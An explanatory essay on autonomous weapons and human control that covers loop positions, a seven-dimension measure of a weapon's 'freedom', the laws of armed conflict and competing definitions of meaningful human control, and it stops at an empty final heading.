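# Should a Human Always Decide When a Weapon Kills? Human Control and the Freedom of Autonomous Weapons

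## Autonomous weapons and the three human roles

An autonomous weapon is one that can select and attack targets without further human action once a person has activated it. Some are old and mechanically simple. Naval mines qualify, as do the radar-guided guns that many warships carry against incoming missiles. Others are more recent, such as drones that circle over an area for hours and dive on whatever matches a stored description. Since about 2012, governments, soldiers, lawyers and campaigners have argued over whether armed forces may use such weapons at all, and how much of the decision to kill must stay with a person.

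In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, explains how an autonomous weapon attacks. The weapon's sensors measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, sound or a radio signal. It compares the measurement with a target profile, a general description of what counts as a valid target, and attacks if they match. Either artificial intelligence or a crude fuse can do the matching. In both cases, the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when or where, according to an ICRC position paper (2026).

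### The steps of an attack

American forces divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Benitez (2017), in *It's About Time*, gives the timing of one airstrike from the Iraq war. At about 2 p.m. on 7 April 2003 someone reported Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood. At 2.48 p.m. a B-1 bomber changed course to strike, and by 3 p.m. there was a large crater. (Hussein was alive. American troops captured him that December.)

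To examine human approval, it helps to divide an attack more finely, into finding, identifying, tracking, selecting, deciding, firing and assessing. Suppose an enemy launches a missile at a warship that carries a Phalanx, an American 20-millimetre gun with its own radar and computer. The radar finds the missile by sending out pulses and picking up the reflections. According to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the computer identifies the missile by checking whether it is coming closer, whether it will hit the ship if it keeps to its predicted path, and whether its speed lies between a set minimum and maximum. Tracking means repeating the measurements as the missile moves. If several missiles arrive together, the computer selects the most imminent threat. The remaining steps are deciding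 to shoot, firing, and checking whether the target is still coming.

Machines can carry out this whole sequence, and have done so for decades. The U.S. Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021) lists search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment among the functions that the Phalanx gun performs by itself, and the Navy first installed one in 1980. A SIPRI survey found 154 military systems with some automation in targeting. In 50 of them a human kept the decision to attack, while 49 could attack without a human's direct involvement. Public sources did not show which was true of another 31, and the remaining 24 were almost all unarmed surveillance systems. The survey was a sample and left out guided missiles, so it shows that the practice was well established by 2017 but not its full extent.

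The software that SIPRI surveyed was weak at identifying targets. It could recognise large, well-defined military objects, such as tanks by their shape and height and submarines by their sound, but bad weather or a cluttered background sharply raised the rate of false detections. Robotic sentry guns could detect people but could not tell soldiers from civilians. Targeting systems have since begun to use machine learning, but the ICRC found in 2025 that armed forces still generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians.

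Human decisions begin long before a weapon fires. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, describe a cycle in which commanders set goals, draw up targets and choose the means of attack, execute the mission, and then assess it. Autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, where they apply a general decision that humans made earlier ("radars of this type, in this area") to a particular object. The debate is about whether a human must also decide on each particular object, since nobody in it seriously proposes removing humans from the general decision.

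### In, on and out of the loop

In 2012 the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by what the human does at this point, and its terms are still used. A human is *in the loop* if the weapon cannot attack until a person approves that engagement. An engagement is one attack on one target, from the decision to fire to the weapon's effect. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out of the loop* if the weapon attacks by itself and nobody can intervene in time.

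The ship's gun can work in all three ways. In manual mode, the computer finds the missile, judges it a threat and displays a recommendation to fire, but the gun shoots only when an operator fires it. The operator is in the loop, even though the machine has done the first four of the seven steps before the human acts. In automatic mode, the computer also opens fire and checks the result, while a sailor at a control panel can override it, which puts the sailor on the loop. The practical difference is that if the sailor does nothing, the gun shoots in automatic mode but not in manual mode.

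For the out-of-the-loop setting there is no third switch. The gun is still in automatic mode, but the missile arrives so fast that the sailor's power to stop the shooting exists only on paper. *Warfare*, an encyclopedia entry, makes this argument: the *Warfare* (2026) entry treats the line between on and out of the loop as one of degree, and places Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome on the far side of it because no human can monitor and react at the machine's pace. SIPRI, by contrast, counts such defences as on the loop, since a supervisor can abort the attack. Each description fits some cases. A sailor may have time to stop the gun from firing on a slow aircraft and none to stop it from firing on a fast missile, so the same gun on the same evening can pass from one role to the other. (How many seconds ship defences really leave is a matter for the discussion of speed.)

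Other weapons do have a setting for each role. The South Korean company DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II, a sentry gun that detects people, to carry out every step without a human. SIPRI reports that prospective buyers worried about mistakes, and that DODAAM then offered three modes, one of which requires an operator to enter a password and give the firing command by hand. The company said in 2017 that every customer had chosen that mode.

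### Four familiar weapons

A **naval mine** explodes when a passing ship's noise, magnetic field or pressure wave matches its setting. Nobody approves the attack and usually nobody can call it off, so the human is out of the loop. The ICRC classes mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, but the US Defense Department excludes them from its policy on autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Defense Primer* (2026).

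A pilot firing a **homing missile** picks out a particular aircraft, and the missile follows that aircraft's heat or radar reflection. The pilot is in the loop, although he or she may be unable to recall the missile after launch. Both the ICRC and the Pentagon hold that locking on to a target a human has chosen does not make a weapon autonomous. A small change can make such a missile autonomous. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile can be given an area instead of a target, and it then searches that area for armoured vehicles.

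A **loitering munition** is a drone that carries its own warhead and crashes into its target. Israel's Harpy belongs to the first generation of these weapons, from the late 1980s and early 1990s. It flies to a set area, searches for radar signals and dives on a transmitter that fits its profile, all without human approval. A later version, the Harop, also has a mode in which an operator watches through a camera and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. According to SIPRI, Azerbaijan reportedly used a mode of this kind in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016 to hit six Armenian targets, including a bus full of volunteers.

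The **armed drone with an automatic final approach** is the hardest to classify. An operator flies it over a video link, marks a vehicle, and lets it steer itself through the last stretch, where jamming might cut the link. *Stop Saying “AI”* (2026) discusses this "last mile targeting" for weapons with limited autonomy or a lost connection. The human was in the loop if the operator marked that vehicle, as with the homing missile, but out of the loop if the link failed earlier and the software picked a vehicle on its own, though an observer on the ground could not tell the two attacks apart.

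### Three rules of the law of armed conflict

Much of the later argument depends on whether anyone can obey the law of armed conflict without approving each attack. Three of the law's rules matter most, and the ICRC's 2025 paper sets them out.

*Distinction* requires fighters to attack only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. It also protects combatants who have surrendered or are wounded and defenceless. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, are military by nature, while others become lawful targets only because of how they are being used at the time. A civilian truck that an army has requisitioned to carry soldiers is a military objective while it carries them, but the ICRC points out that fleeing civilians may be driving trucks of the same shape. A target profile can therefore be used to identify tanks as lawful targets far more reliably than trucks.

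*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The attacker has to weigh the two beforehand, and there is no formula for doing so. An enemy tank matches the same target profile whether it is in an empty desert or beside a block of flats, but attacking it beside the flats may be unlawful. SIPRI found in 2017 that no existing system could detect whether civilians surrounded its target.

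*Precautions in attack* require attackers to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that it would break the other two rules. The law requires what is feasible, meaning practically possible in the circumstances. The duty to cancel is hard to fulfil with a weapon that nobody can stop.

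None of these rules mentions approval of each engagement. The ICRC insists that the legal duties fall on humans, who cannot pass them to a machine. But it argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a human activates it, so the user must make sure at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time during its operation, would be lawful. The ICRC concedes that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If its reading is right, the law requires humans to judge all possible engagements in advance, and anyone who wants a human to approve each one needs a further premise, perhaps that nobody can make the advance judgement reliably except for very narrow uses.

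### How the dispute arose

The Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons on 21 November 2012. It defined an autonomous weapon in nearly the same words that most participants in the debate still use. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported at the time that the directive's stated aim was to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", broadly attacks on people or objects that the operators had not meant to hit. The possible causes listed were human error, coding errors, jamming and decoys, among others. In the same year Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*.

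States then began talks in Geneva in 2014, under the UN convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. The talks started as informal meetings of experts and became a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2017. In 2025 they spread from Geneva to New York, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). The Pentagon revised its directive in 2023 but kept the substance of the old definition, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted.

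### The claim under test

People who say that "a human must decide" can mean quite different things. Three versions need separating:

- *Approval*: every lethal engagement, by any weapon, needs prior human approval.
- *Supervision*: a human must watch the weapon while it is active and be able to stop an attack in time.
- *Authorisation*: a human must approve the mission, by activating the weapon for a given purpose, but need not approve or watch each attack.

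The approval claim, which is the one being tested, is worded strictly. "Prior" means that the power to veto is not enough, because an operator's silence does not count as approval. "Every" means that each target needs its own approval. An officer who points out six particular tanks has approved six engagements, but one who releases a missile against any tanks in the valley has approved none in this sense. The US category of semi-autonomous weapons is looser, because it lets an operator select a "specific target group". "Lethal" has to cover any attack with force that could kill, whether or not the user expects anyone to be there. Phalanx mostly faces missiles with nobody aboard, but it can also fire on aircraft, and a test of path and speed does not reveal whether a target has a crew. The claim also covers mines, since it applies to "any weapon".

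Supervision and authorisation require less of the human before each shot than approval does, but supervision requires that a human be able to stop the weapon, which approval does not. A homing missile that nobody can recall meets the approval rule and fails the supervision rule. Someone who wants both human approval and a working way to stop the weapon has to argue for both.

Applying the approval claim literally would end the use of naval mines, the Harpy, and every ship's gun in automatic mode. SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, and all would have to keep them in manual mode. Some prominent critics ask for less than this. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and those with unpredictable effects, and that restricts the rest, which would leave some unapproved attacks lawful. The US position is close to authorisation. The Congressional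 Research Service explains that "human judgment over the use of force" does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use it.

Such a universal claim is also easy to attack, because one justified exception defeats it. The automatic gun firing at a missile over open sea is the obvious candidate, but it would prove very little about other weapons. A captain who switches on the gun for a few minutes has authorised a mission, and so has a commander who sends a drone to search a city for a week for anything resembling a military truck. The two missions differ in how much the human left open about the targets, the area, the duration, the number of attacks and the chance of stopping them.

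## How to measure a weapon's freedom

*System freedom* is the range of targets, places, times, numbers of attacks and plans left to the machine after a human activates it. The ship's captain and the drone commander leave their weapons very different amounts of it. System freedom depends as much on how people use a weapon as on how engineers built it. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes an early homing torpedo, the German Wren of World War II, which ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews fired it at a ship they had already found, so a human had chosen the target. If a crew had fired it into empty ocean in the hope that a ship would turn up, they would probably have wasted it, but the same torpedo would have had far more freedom.

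### Seven dimensions

Freedom has at least seven dimensions, and a rough rating of low, medium or high is possible on each.

The *breadth of the target profile* is low if a human has picked out one object, medium if the profile covers a class, such as radars that transmit a certain signal, and high if it covers several classes, or people. *Area* runs from the reach of a single gun, or the flight path to one target, through tens of square kilometres to hundreds or more. *Duration* runs from minutes through hours to days. Together, these determine how many matching objects the weapon will encounter and how little its user can know about each beforehand. The user's knowledge also becomes outdated. Some cruise missiles fly for several hours, as Scharre and Horowitz point out, so even a strike on a fixed building can rest on old information about who is nearby.

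The *number of attacks* may be one, several, or many (dozens or more). The *setting* covers how cluttered the surroundings are and how quickly they change. It counts as part of a machine's freedom, even though nobody programs it, because the same instruction leaves more to the software in a market town than in a desert. The town has many more objects that resemble a target and many more things that a strike could destroy.

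*Replanning* is low if the weapon follows fixed rules, medium if it can change its route or divide targets among several drones, and high if it can change its methods and intermediate goals. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), an essay from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes high replanning as something armies will need. A human would give the system a goal, and the system would plan its own route, find the target and choose how to strike it.

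The last measure is *recall*, or whether a human can stop the weapon before it does harm. Freedom is low if someone can and high if nobody can. Many automatic defences fall in between. Scharre and Horowitz note that the crews may be too late to prevent a wrong shot but can prevent the next one.

### What older scales leave out

Engineers were grading automation long before anyone campaigned about autonomous weapons. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, introduced the best-known scale, which has ten levels. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time.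 At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. Afterwards, it always informs the human at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the human.

Moving from level 5 to level 6 takes the human from in the loop to on the loop. The scale is finer than the three loop positions because it also separates kinds of advice. But each level describes only who decides, so level 5 includes both a computer that waits for approval before it closes one valve and a computer that waits for approval before it bombs a list of two hundred buildings.

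A single level also fits badly when one machine does several jobs. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions, each with its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. In manual mode, the Phalanx gun would score high on acquiring and analysing, in the middle on selecting, where the computer only recommends, and low on carrying out. Four levels describe the gun much better than one, but they still leave out how far it reaches and how long it stays on. The paper lists the consequences of a wrong decision among the things a designer should weigh, but as a separate criterion for judging a design and not as part of the scale.

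In their work on weapons, Scharre and Horowitz abandoned levels of autonomy, as a Pentagon advisory board had done in 2012. They argue that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the command relationship between human and machine (the human's position relative to the loop), the machine's complexity, and the type of decision the machine takes over. They compare a mine with a toaster. Both work with no human in the loop and use a very simple switch, so only the type of decision explains why the mine is so much more dangerous.

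This removes a good deal of confusion, especially the idea that a smarter machine must be under looser control. But suppose one commander sends a radar-hunting drone to search four square kilometres for ten minutes, and another sends the same drone to search four hundred for three hours. The command relationship, the complexity and the type of decision are identical. Only the drone's freedom differs, and the second commander has left far more to it. Scharre and Horowitz rely on this difference when they discuss real weapons. They count a homing missile that finds its target after launch as human-directed because its seeker has a narrow view and little time to look, while a loitering munition has a wide area and plenty of time.

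### Six systems compared

The ratings below are judgments about one typical use of each system, and would differ for another use. The ship's gun is in automatic mode for a few minutes on open sea. The pilot fires the missile at one aircraft, high above the ground. The radar hunter is a Harpy. The sentry gun is set to fire at people without approval. The swarm looks for armoured vehicles in farmland with villages. The planning agent is AI software that drafts strikes for a whole campaign and revises them as results come in. An officer approves each strike. "High" always means more freedom, so a high rating for recall means nobody can call the weapon back.

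| System | Target profile | Area | Duration | Attacks | Setting | Replanning | Recall | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-defence gun | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | On the loop |
| Missile locked on before launch | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | High | In the loop |
| Radar-hunting munition | Medium | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High | Out of the loop |
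| Border sentry gun | High | Low | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | On the loop |
| Vehicle-hunting swarm | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | Medium | On the loop, or out of it under jamming |
| Strike-planning agent | High | High | High | High | High | High | Low | In the loop |

The sentry gun is rated as having a very broad profile and a very small area. *Warfare* gives the example of a gun that a commander sets to attack anything that moves within a given place, which is about as broad as a profile can get. It is unclear whether South Korea's border gun, the SGR-A1, has ever worked like this. Scharre and Horowitz found that sources disagreed on whether it could fire with a person only supervising or needed a person to authorise each shot.

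Companies already advertise something close to this swarm. According to the July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the American company Anduril sells Altius drones that can recognise and track targets and coordinate as a swarm under one operator.

The planning agent goes slightly beyond what armed forces have publicly described. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Pentagon had used many AI decision-support systems to plan strikes in the Iran war. Scale AI, an American company, has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. Just Security notes that it is unclear where such systems fall in the Pentagon's categories.

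### Freedom without a missing human

The missile and the planning agent both have a human in the loop, but they are at opposite ends of the table. The missile has almost no freedom, except that nobody can call it back. The planning agent has the most freedom on every dimension except recall. The ship's gun fires without anyone's approval, yet it rates below the planning agent on the other six dimensions.

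Someone might object that the agent has no freedom in any sense that matters, because nothing explodes until an officer agrees. It is true that the officer can refuse any strike on the list. But suppose the software has looked at 40,000 buildings and proposed 200. The officer decides about the 200, and the software has already decided about the other 39,800. If destroying a certain bridge would have made it unnecessary to bomb a block of flats, and the software left out the bridge, the officer is choosing between bombing the flats and doing nothing. The captain of the ship is in almost the reverse position. The captain approves no single shot but has settled nearly everything in advance, including the place, the minutes and the kind of object. (Whether officers do catch the bad entries on a list is an empirical matter, and the evidence on it comes later.)

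A military can also change the loop position without changing anything else. Anduril has marketed the Altius with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. So the company or its customers have changed the human's role without reducing the drone's search area or flight time.

Recall is the only dimension partly tied to the loop, because a human can't be on the loop if nobody can stop the weapon in time. Recall still differs from approval, as the homing missile example showed.

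American policy mostly classifies weapons by the human's place in the loop. The Congressional Research Service (2026) says the Pentagon's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets. CSIS complains that officials apply these categories to the drone or missile and overlook the software that commands it. CSIS proposes that any software agent able to select and engage targets without further human intervention should count as an autonomous weapon. This definition would cover software that gives the order to fire. It would probably exclude an agent built only to draft target lists for approval, no matter how long the lists or how wide the war, because the test would still be whether a human intervenes.

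### A group of targets or a class of targets

The Pentagon's categories do depend on freedom at one point. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the revised text of its directive, classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It defines such a group as "a discrete group of potential targets", such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class of targets does not qualify, nor does a type, such as one model of tank.

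An officer who points out six tanks could in principle list them, but if the officer only describes the targets as "any tanks in the valley", nobody knows which vehicles will fit the description until the weapon finds them. A weapon used with only a description is autonomous, and most such weapons need a review by senior officials that semi-autonomous ones don't need.

Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb, the drone attack on airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, was a fairly clear case of humans pointing weapons at targets. Operators selected the final target groups on their screens, according to Just Security, and the drones had software that let them continue if they lost the radio link. The targets were also parked aircraft, which were unlikely to move before the drones reached them.

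The definition, though, sets no limit on how many targets a group may contain or how far apart they may be, and Just Security argues that the Pentagon should explain how closely linked the targets in a group must be. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. The semi-autonomous category also includes missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Such a missile flies to a point, switches on its seeker and attacks what it finds there. It qualifies if its users follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view. The missile searches for objects that fit a description, so its classification depends on it finding the same objects the operator chose.

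### The tanks that scattered

Just Security describes a case in which they differ. A reconnaissance aircraft spots a formation of enemy tanks. Twenty minutes later, a brigade launches a swarm of drones against that formation, but by the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up to look for cover. May the swarm search the area for them one by one?

At launch, the order was plainly directed at a specific target group. Whether it still is on arrival depends on how the drones identify the tanks. If another aircraft has followed each tank and passes on its position, the swarm is still attacking the tanks that a human selected. The same would be true if the drones could recognise individual vehicles, which Scharre and Horowitz thought might become possible. But if the drones recognise only the shape of a tank, the order has changed from "those tanks" to "any tank around here" without anyone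 issuing a new one.

A defender of the attack could answer that if there are no other tanks in the area, a swarm sent to attack "any tank around here" will hit only the ones the commander chose. The Pentagon accepts this reasoning for missiles that lock on after launch. It is a good answer when the area is small, but a tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in twenty minutes. If the tanks began to disperse when the aircraft saw them, by then they could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres. Cover and bad ground would shrink the circle, and the drones' flight time would enlarge it.

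Suppose the formation had ten tanks and the countryside has one other tank for every 50 square kilometres. The circle then contains about six tanks that nobody selected, and if the swarm cannot tell them apart from the formation's, nearly 40 per cent of its strikes will hit one of those six. If the ten tanks had stayed together within one square kilometre, the same drones, with the same software and the same order, would have hit a tank that nobody selected in about 0.2 per cent of strikes.

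Many of the other tanks may be lawful targets that the commander would gladly destroy, but some may not be, because their crews have surrendered. Even a swarm that recognized its targets perfectly could endanger civilians the commander hadn't considered. The commander approved an attack on tanks in open country, and one of them is now parked between two farmhouses. The swarm could attack it and still pass the Pentagon's test, because the target group is defined by what the targets are, regardless of their surroundings. But the commander had judged the risk to civilians for a different place.

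For this reason, it seems wrong to treat the original approval as still valid merely because the tanks are the same. Just Security says more cautiously that the search would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether the commander could be held responsible for unlawful strikes that followed. Under another passage of the directive, a weapon that cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended should stop or ask an operator before continuing. If jamming prevents the drones from asking, they should stop.

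### Can the dimensions make one score?

Adding up the ratings is not a sound way to compare the weapons, though it is convenient and the resulting order looks sensible. With low as 1, medium as 2 and high as 3, the missile gets 9 points, the ship's gun 10, the radar hunter 14, the sentry gun 14, the swarm 16 and the planning agent 19.

The numbers are arbitrary. High is more than medium, but the ratings don't define how much more. If high counts as 10 instead of 3, the missile gets 16 points and the ship's gun still gets 10, so the missile now ranks above the gun. The radar hunter and the sentry gun still tie, but their scores don't reflect differences a commander would want to know about. The radar hunter may travel a long way and attack one object of a kind that civilians seldom own, while the sentry gun stays in one place for months and shoots at people.

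Adding also assumes that each dimension contributes the same amount whatever the others are. Suppose a weapon searches an area of *A* square kilometres with *d* lookalikes (objects that match its profile but are not proper targets) per square kilometre. If it carries *M* munitions that can each hit one object, the number of wrong hits cannot exceed the smaller of *M* and *d* × *A*. Over 500 square kilometres of empty sea, *d* is close to zero, so the large area does almost no harm. Over 500 square kilometres of countryside with one lookalike per 100 square kilometres, a drone with one warhead can hit one of the five lookalikes, while a swarm of forty such drones can hit all five. Over the same area of city, with one lookalike per square kilometre, all forty drones could hit wrong objects. A fixed number of points per square kilometre cannot capture the effect of a larger area, because that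 effect depends on the setting and the number of munitions.

One high value can also outweigh several low ones. A gun that covers only 200 metres of a village street for ten minutes, and is not allowed to change its plan, would have a modest total. But if its profile is "any person", it should alarm everyone, because the low ratings limit how many people it can shoot without ensuring that they are the right people.

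Replanning is a special case because it can undo the other ratings. A low rating for area means little if the software may extend its own search when it finds nothing, and a narrow target profile means little if the software may decide that fuel trucks would serve the mission just as well. These ratings describe how the weapon is expected to behave, and a system with wide power to replan may behave differently. Physical limits bound harm more reliably, because a drone with fuel for one hour cannot fly for two hours, however much its software replans.

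A more careful comparison counts one system as having more freedom than another only if it rates at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this test, the swarm and the sentry gun each have more freedom than the ship's gun, and the radar hunter has more than the missile, however the dimensions are weighted. The test ranks only these three of the fifteen possible pairs. Without recall, the dimension most closely tied to the human's role, it ranks eleven, and the planning agent has more freedom than the other five systems.

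The seven ratings measure how much the human left undecided at activation, not how dangerous the weapon is. A cruise missile with a nuclear warhead, aimed at one building, has very little freedom but could kill a hundred thousand people. The ratings are more useful as a list than as a total, because a regulator can set a threshold on each dimension. A long search or a target profile that includes people would then trigger a stricter rule even if the other ratings were low.

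## What counts as human control

System freedom measures how much a human left undecided. People also disagree about whether what the human did decide amounts to control, partly because they use the word for three different things. One is pressing the button that starts the attack. Another is understanding the attack, including what the target is, who is near it and what the weapon will do. The third is having set limits beforehand on what the weapon may attack, where and for how long.

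Each of these can exist without the others. A private who must press a button whenever a lamp lights up acts without understanding why. An intelligence analyst may fully understand a strike but have no say in it. The captain who switched on the ship's gun set its limits but presses nothing when a missile arrives. So a government can promise human control without committing itself to much. In June 2013, a British minister told Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, adding that a few defensive systems could operate automatically but a person always set their parameters (Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

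### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the treaty rule requiring states to review new weapons, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in response to that kind of assurance. Its *Killer Robots* (2013) disputed a 2011 Defence Ministry note about an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought that letting the aircraft fire without asking would be "only a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system properly assessed distinction and proportionality. Article 36 replied that those rules require moral judgment by someone free to choose otherwise, so better software could not satisfy them.

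Article 36 listed three requirements for human control. The operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, why the object was proposed as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon. A human must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome. Article 36 did not think it was enough for a human to set limits on the weapon, since nobody expects a machine to operate without some human limits.

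This is still slightly looser than a rule that a human must approve every engagement. Article 36 asked for control over each "individual attack", and accepted that one attack may include several target objects. In its view, control stops being meaningful when a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need their own timely consideration. Others soon dropped the words "individual attacks". *Considering How Meaningful Human Control Might Move the Discussion Forward*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warned that "meaningful human control" could then mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over single attacks. The ship's captain arguably controls the weapon system but does not decide on any single attack.

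In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to derive a standard from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. They used the example of the lamp and the button to show what the word "meaningful" excludes. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have seconds to decide, and everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers. Another pilot bombs a building that planners, lawyers and commanders chose days earlier. Crews of automatic defences do not approve individual targets. Horowitz and Scharre considered all of these people to be in control, and drew from their cases three components of meaningful human control: the human makes an informed and conscious decision to use the weapon, has enough information to judge whether that use is lawful, and has trained on the weapon, which engineers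 have tested.

Horowitz and Scharre did not require that humans be able to call the weapon back. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaigning group co-founded by the philosopher Peter Asaro, had demanded this in 2014, along with full awareness of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre replied that nobody could ever recall a stone from a sling, and that commanders have lacked full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

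That is a good answer to anyone who thinks control has always included recall, but it is a poor reason not to require recall now. A stone is in the air for a few seconds and goes roughly where the thrower aimed, whereas a loitering munition may search for hours and choose among objects the user has never seen. The method also guarantees that existing weapons count as under human control. Horowitz and Scharre said openly that a definition excluding uncontroversial weapons would be impractical and that states would be unlikely to adopt it. This is a point about diplomacy and doesn't show that the crews of those weapons have control.

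### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) drew on a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. A man with severe agoraphobia, for example, may see every reason to help a stranger lying in the street but be unable to go outside, so his behaviour does not respond to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treated the weapon, its software and its operators as a single decision process and required it to meet the same two conditions.

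Their first condition is *tracking*. The system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant humans, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The test is counterfactual. Suppose a commander would not strike a house with children inside. The system tracks that reason only if two things are true:

- if children were in the house, the system would register them and hold back;
- if no children were there, it would not report any.

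A good record does not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Similarly, a vehicle recogniser that has never attacked a school bus may never have encountered one. The philosophers did not require perfect reliability, and left it to others to set a reasonable threshold for each purpose.

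The second condition is *tracing*. At least one human involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that other people may rightly hold him or her responsible for them. A single person has to satisfy both parts. Suppose the programmers know exactly how limited the weapon is but assume that its use is the commanders' business. The commanders accept that it is their business but overrate the weapon, because they have had too little training. Nobody has been dishonest, and yet the weapon is outside meaningful human control. (Who is then to blame for a death is part of the later discussion of responsibility.)

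On this account, having a human in the loop is not enough for control. The person may influence one part of the process while the morally important decisions are made elsewhere, or may lack the information, options or mental capacity to respond. Nor is approval just before each attack necessary, though Asaro and others hold that a human must take a "near-time decision" to start every attack. Roorda argued that NATO's targeting procedures are enough, because commanders who follow them will use an autonomous weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with Roorda that control can work at a distance in time and space, but doubted that procedures alone secure it. A general would have to judge, among other things, the weapon's accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that particular place, its resistance to hacking and the training of its operators.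 They also thought that the robots of 2018 would fail the tracking condition if allowed to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings.

Under this theory, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon does what the commander wants. The theory's proponents accepted this odd consequence. It seems right, since otherwise the commander could plead an accident. But it shows that control does not make an attack lawful, and that nobody can design a system for tracking until someone decides whose reasons it should follow.

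### Why the United States speaks of judgment

The American standard predates Article 36's phrase by five months. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required designers of autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept the phrase but replaced "shall be designed" with "will be designed". Human Rights Watch pointed out that "shall" indicates a legal obligation, and complained that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. US policy is more definite about nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, quoted in Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), commits the US to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for actions critical to a president's decision to use them.

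There are several plausible reasons for leaving "appropriate" undefined elsewhere. The official one is that the human role needed varies with the weapon and its use, so any fixed level would be too strict for a ship's gun or too lax for a drone over a city. Another is that the United States may take "control" to mean hands on the weapon, in which case a treaty requiring it would outlaw much of what the country already has. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, notes that a 2018 American working paper repeatedly called it "manual control", a reading he considers too narrow. Vagueness also suits a country with advanced weapons. The law of war already relies on loose phrases such as "all feasible precautions", which leave states some discretion until practice settles what the words mean.

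DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control, defined as a human's ability to "understand and shape" a system's outcomes. Humans could exercise this control when designing and testing the system, operating it or supervising it, and less involvement at one stage would require more at another. This trade-off is reasonable up to a point. Engineers can use thorough testing to estimate how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but not to determine whether a particular vehicle on the road is a bus.

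The standards of human judgment and human control are closer than the dispute over wording suggests, and Horowitz and Scharre's three components could define either. They still differ in that a commander can exercise excellent judgment before launch and have no influence afterwards, while "control" suggests that the human can still affect what happens. The UN expert group now uses both terms, in the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and so postpones the choice between them.

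### Command instead of control

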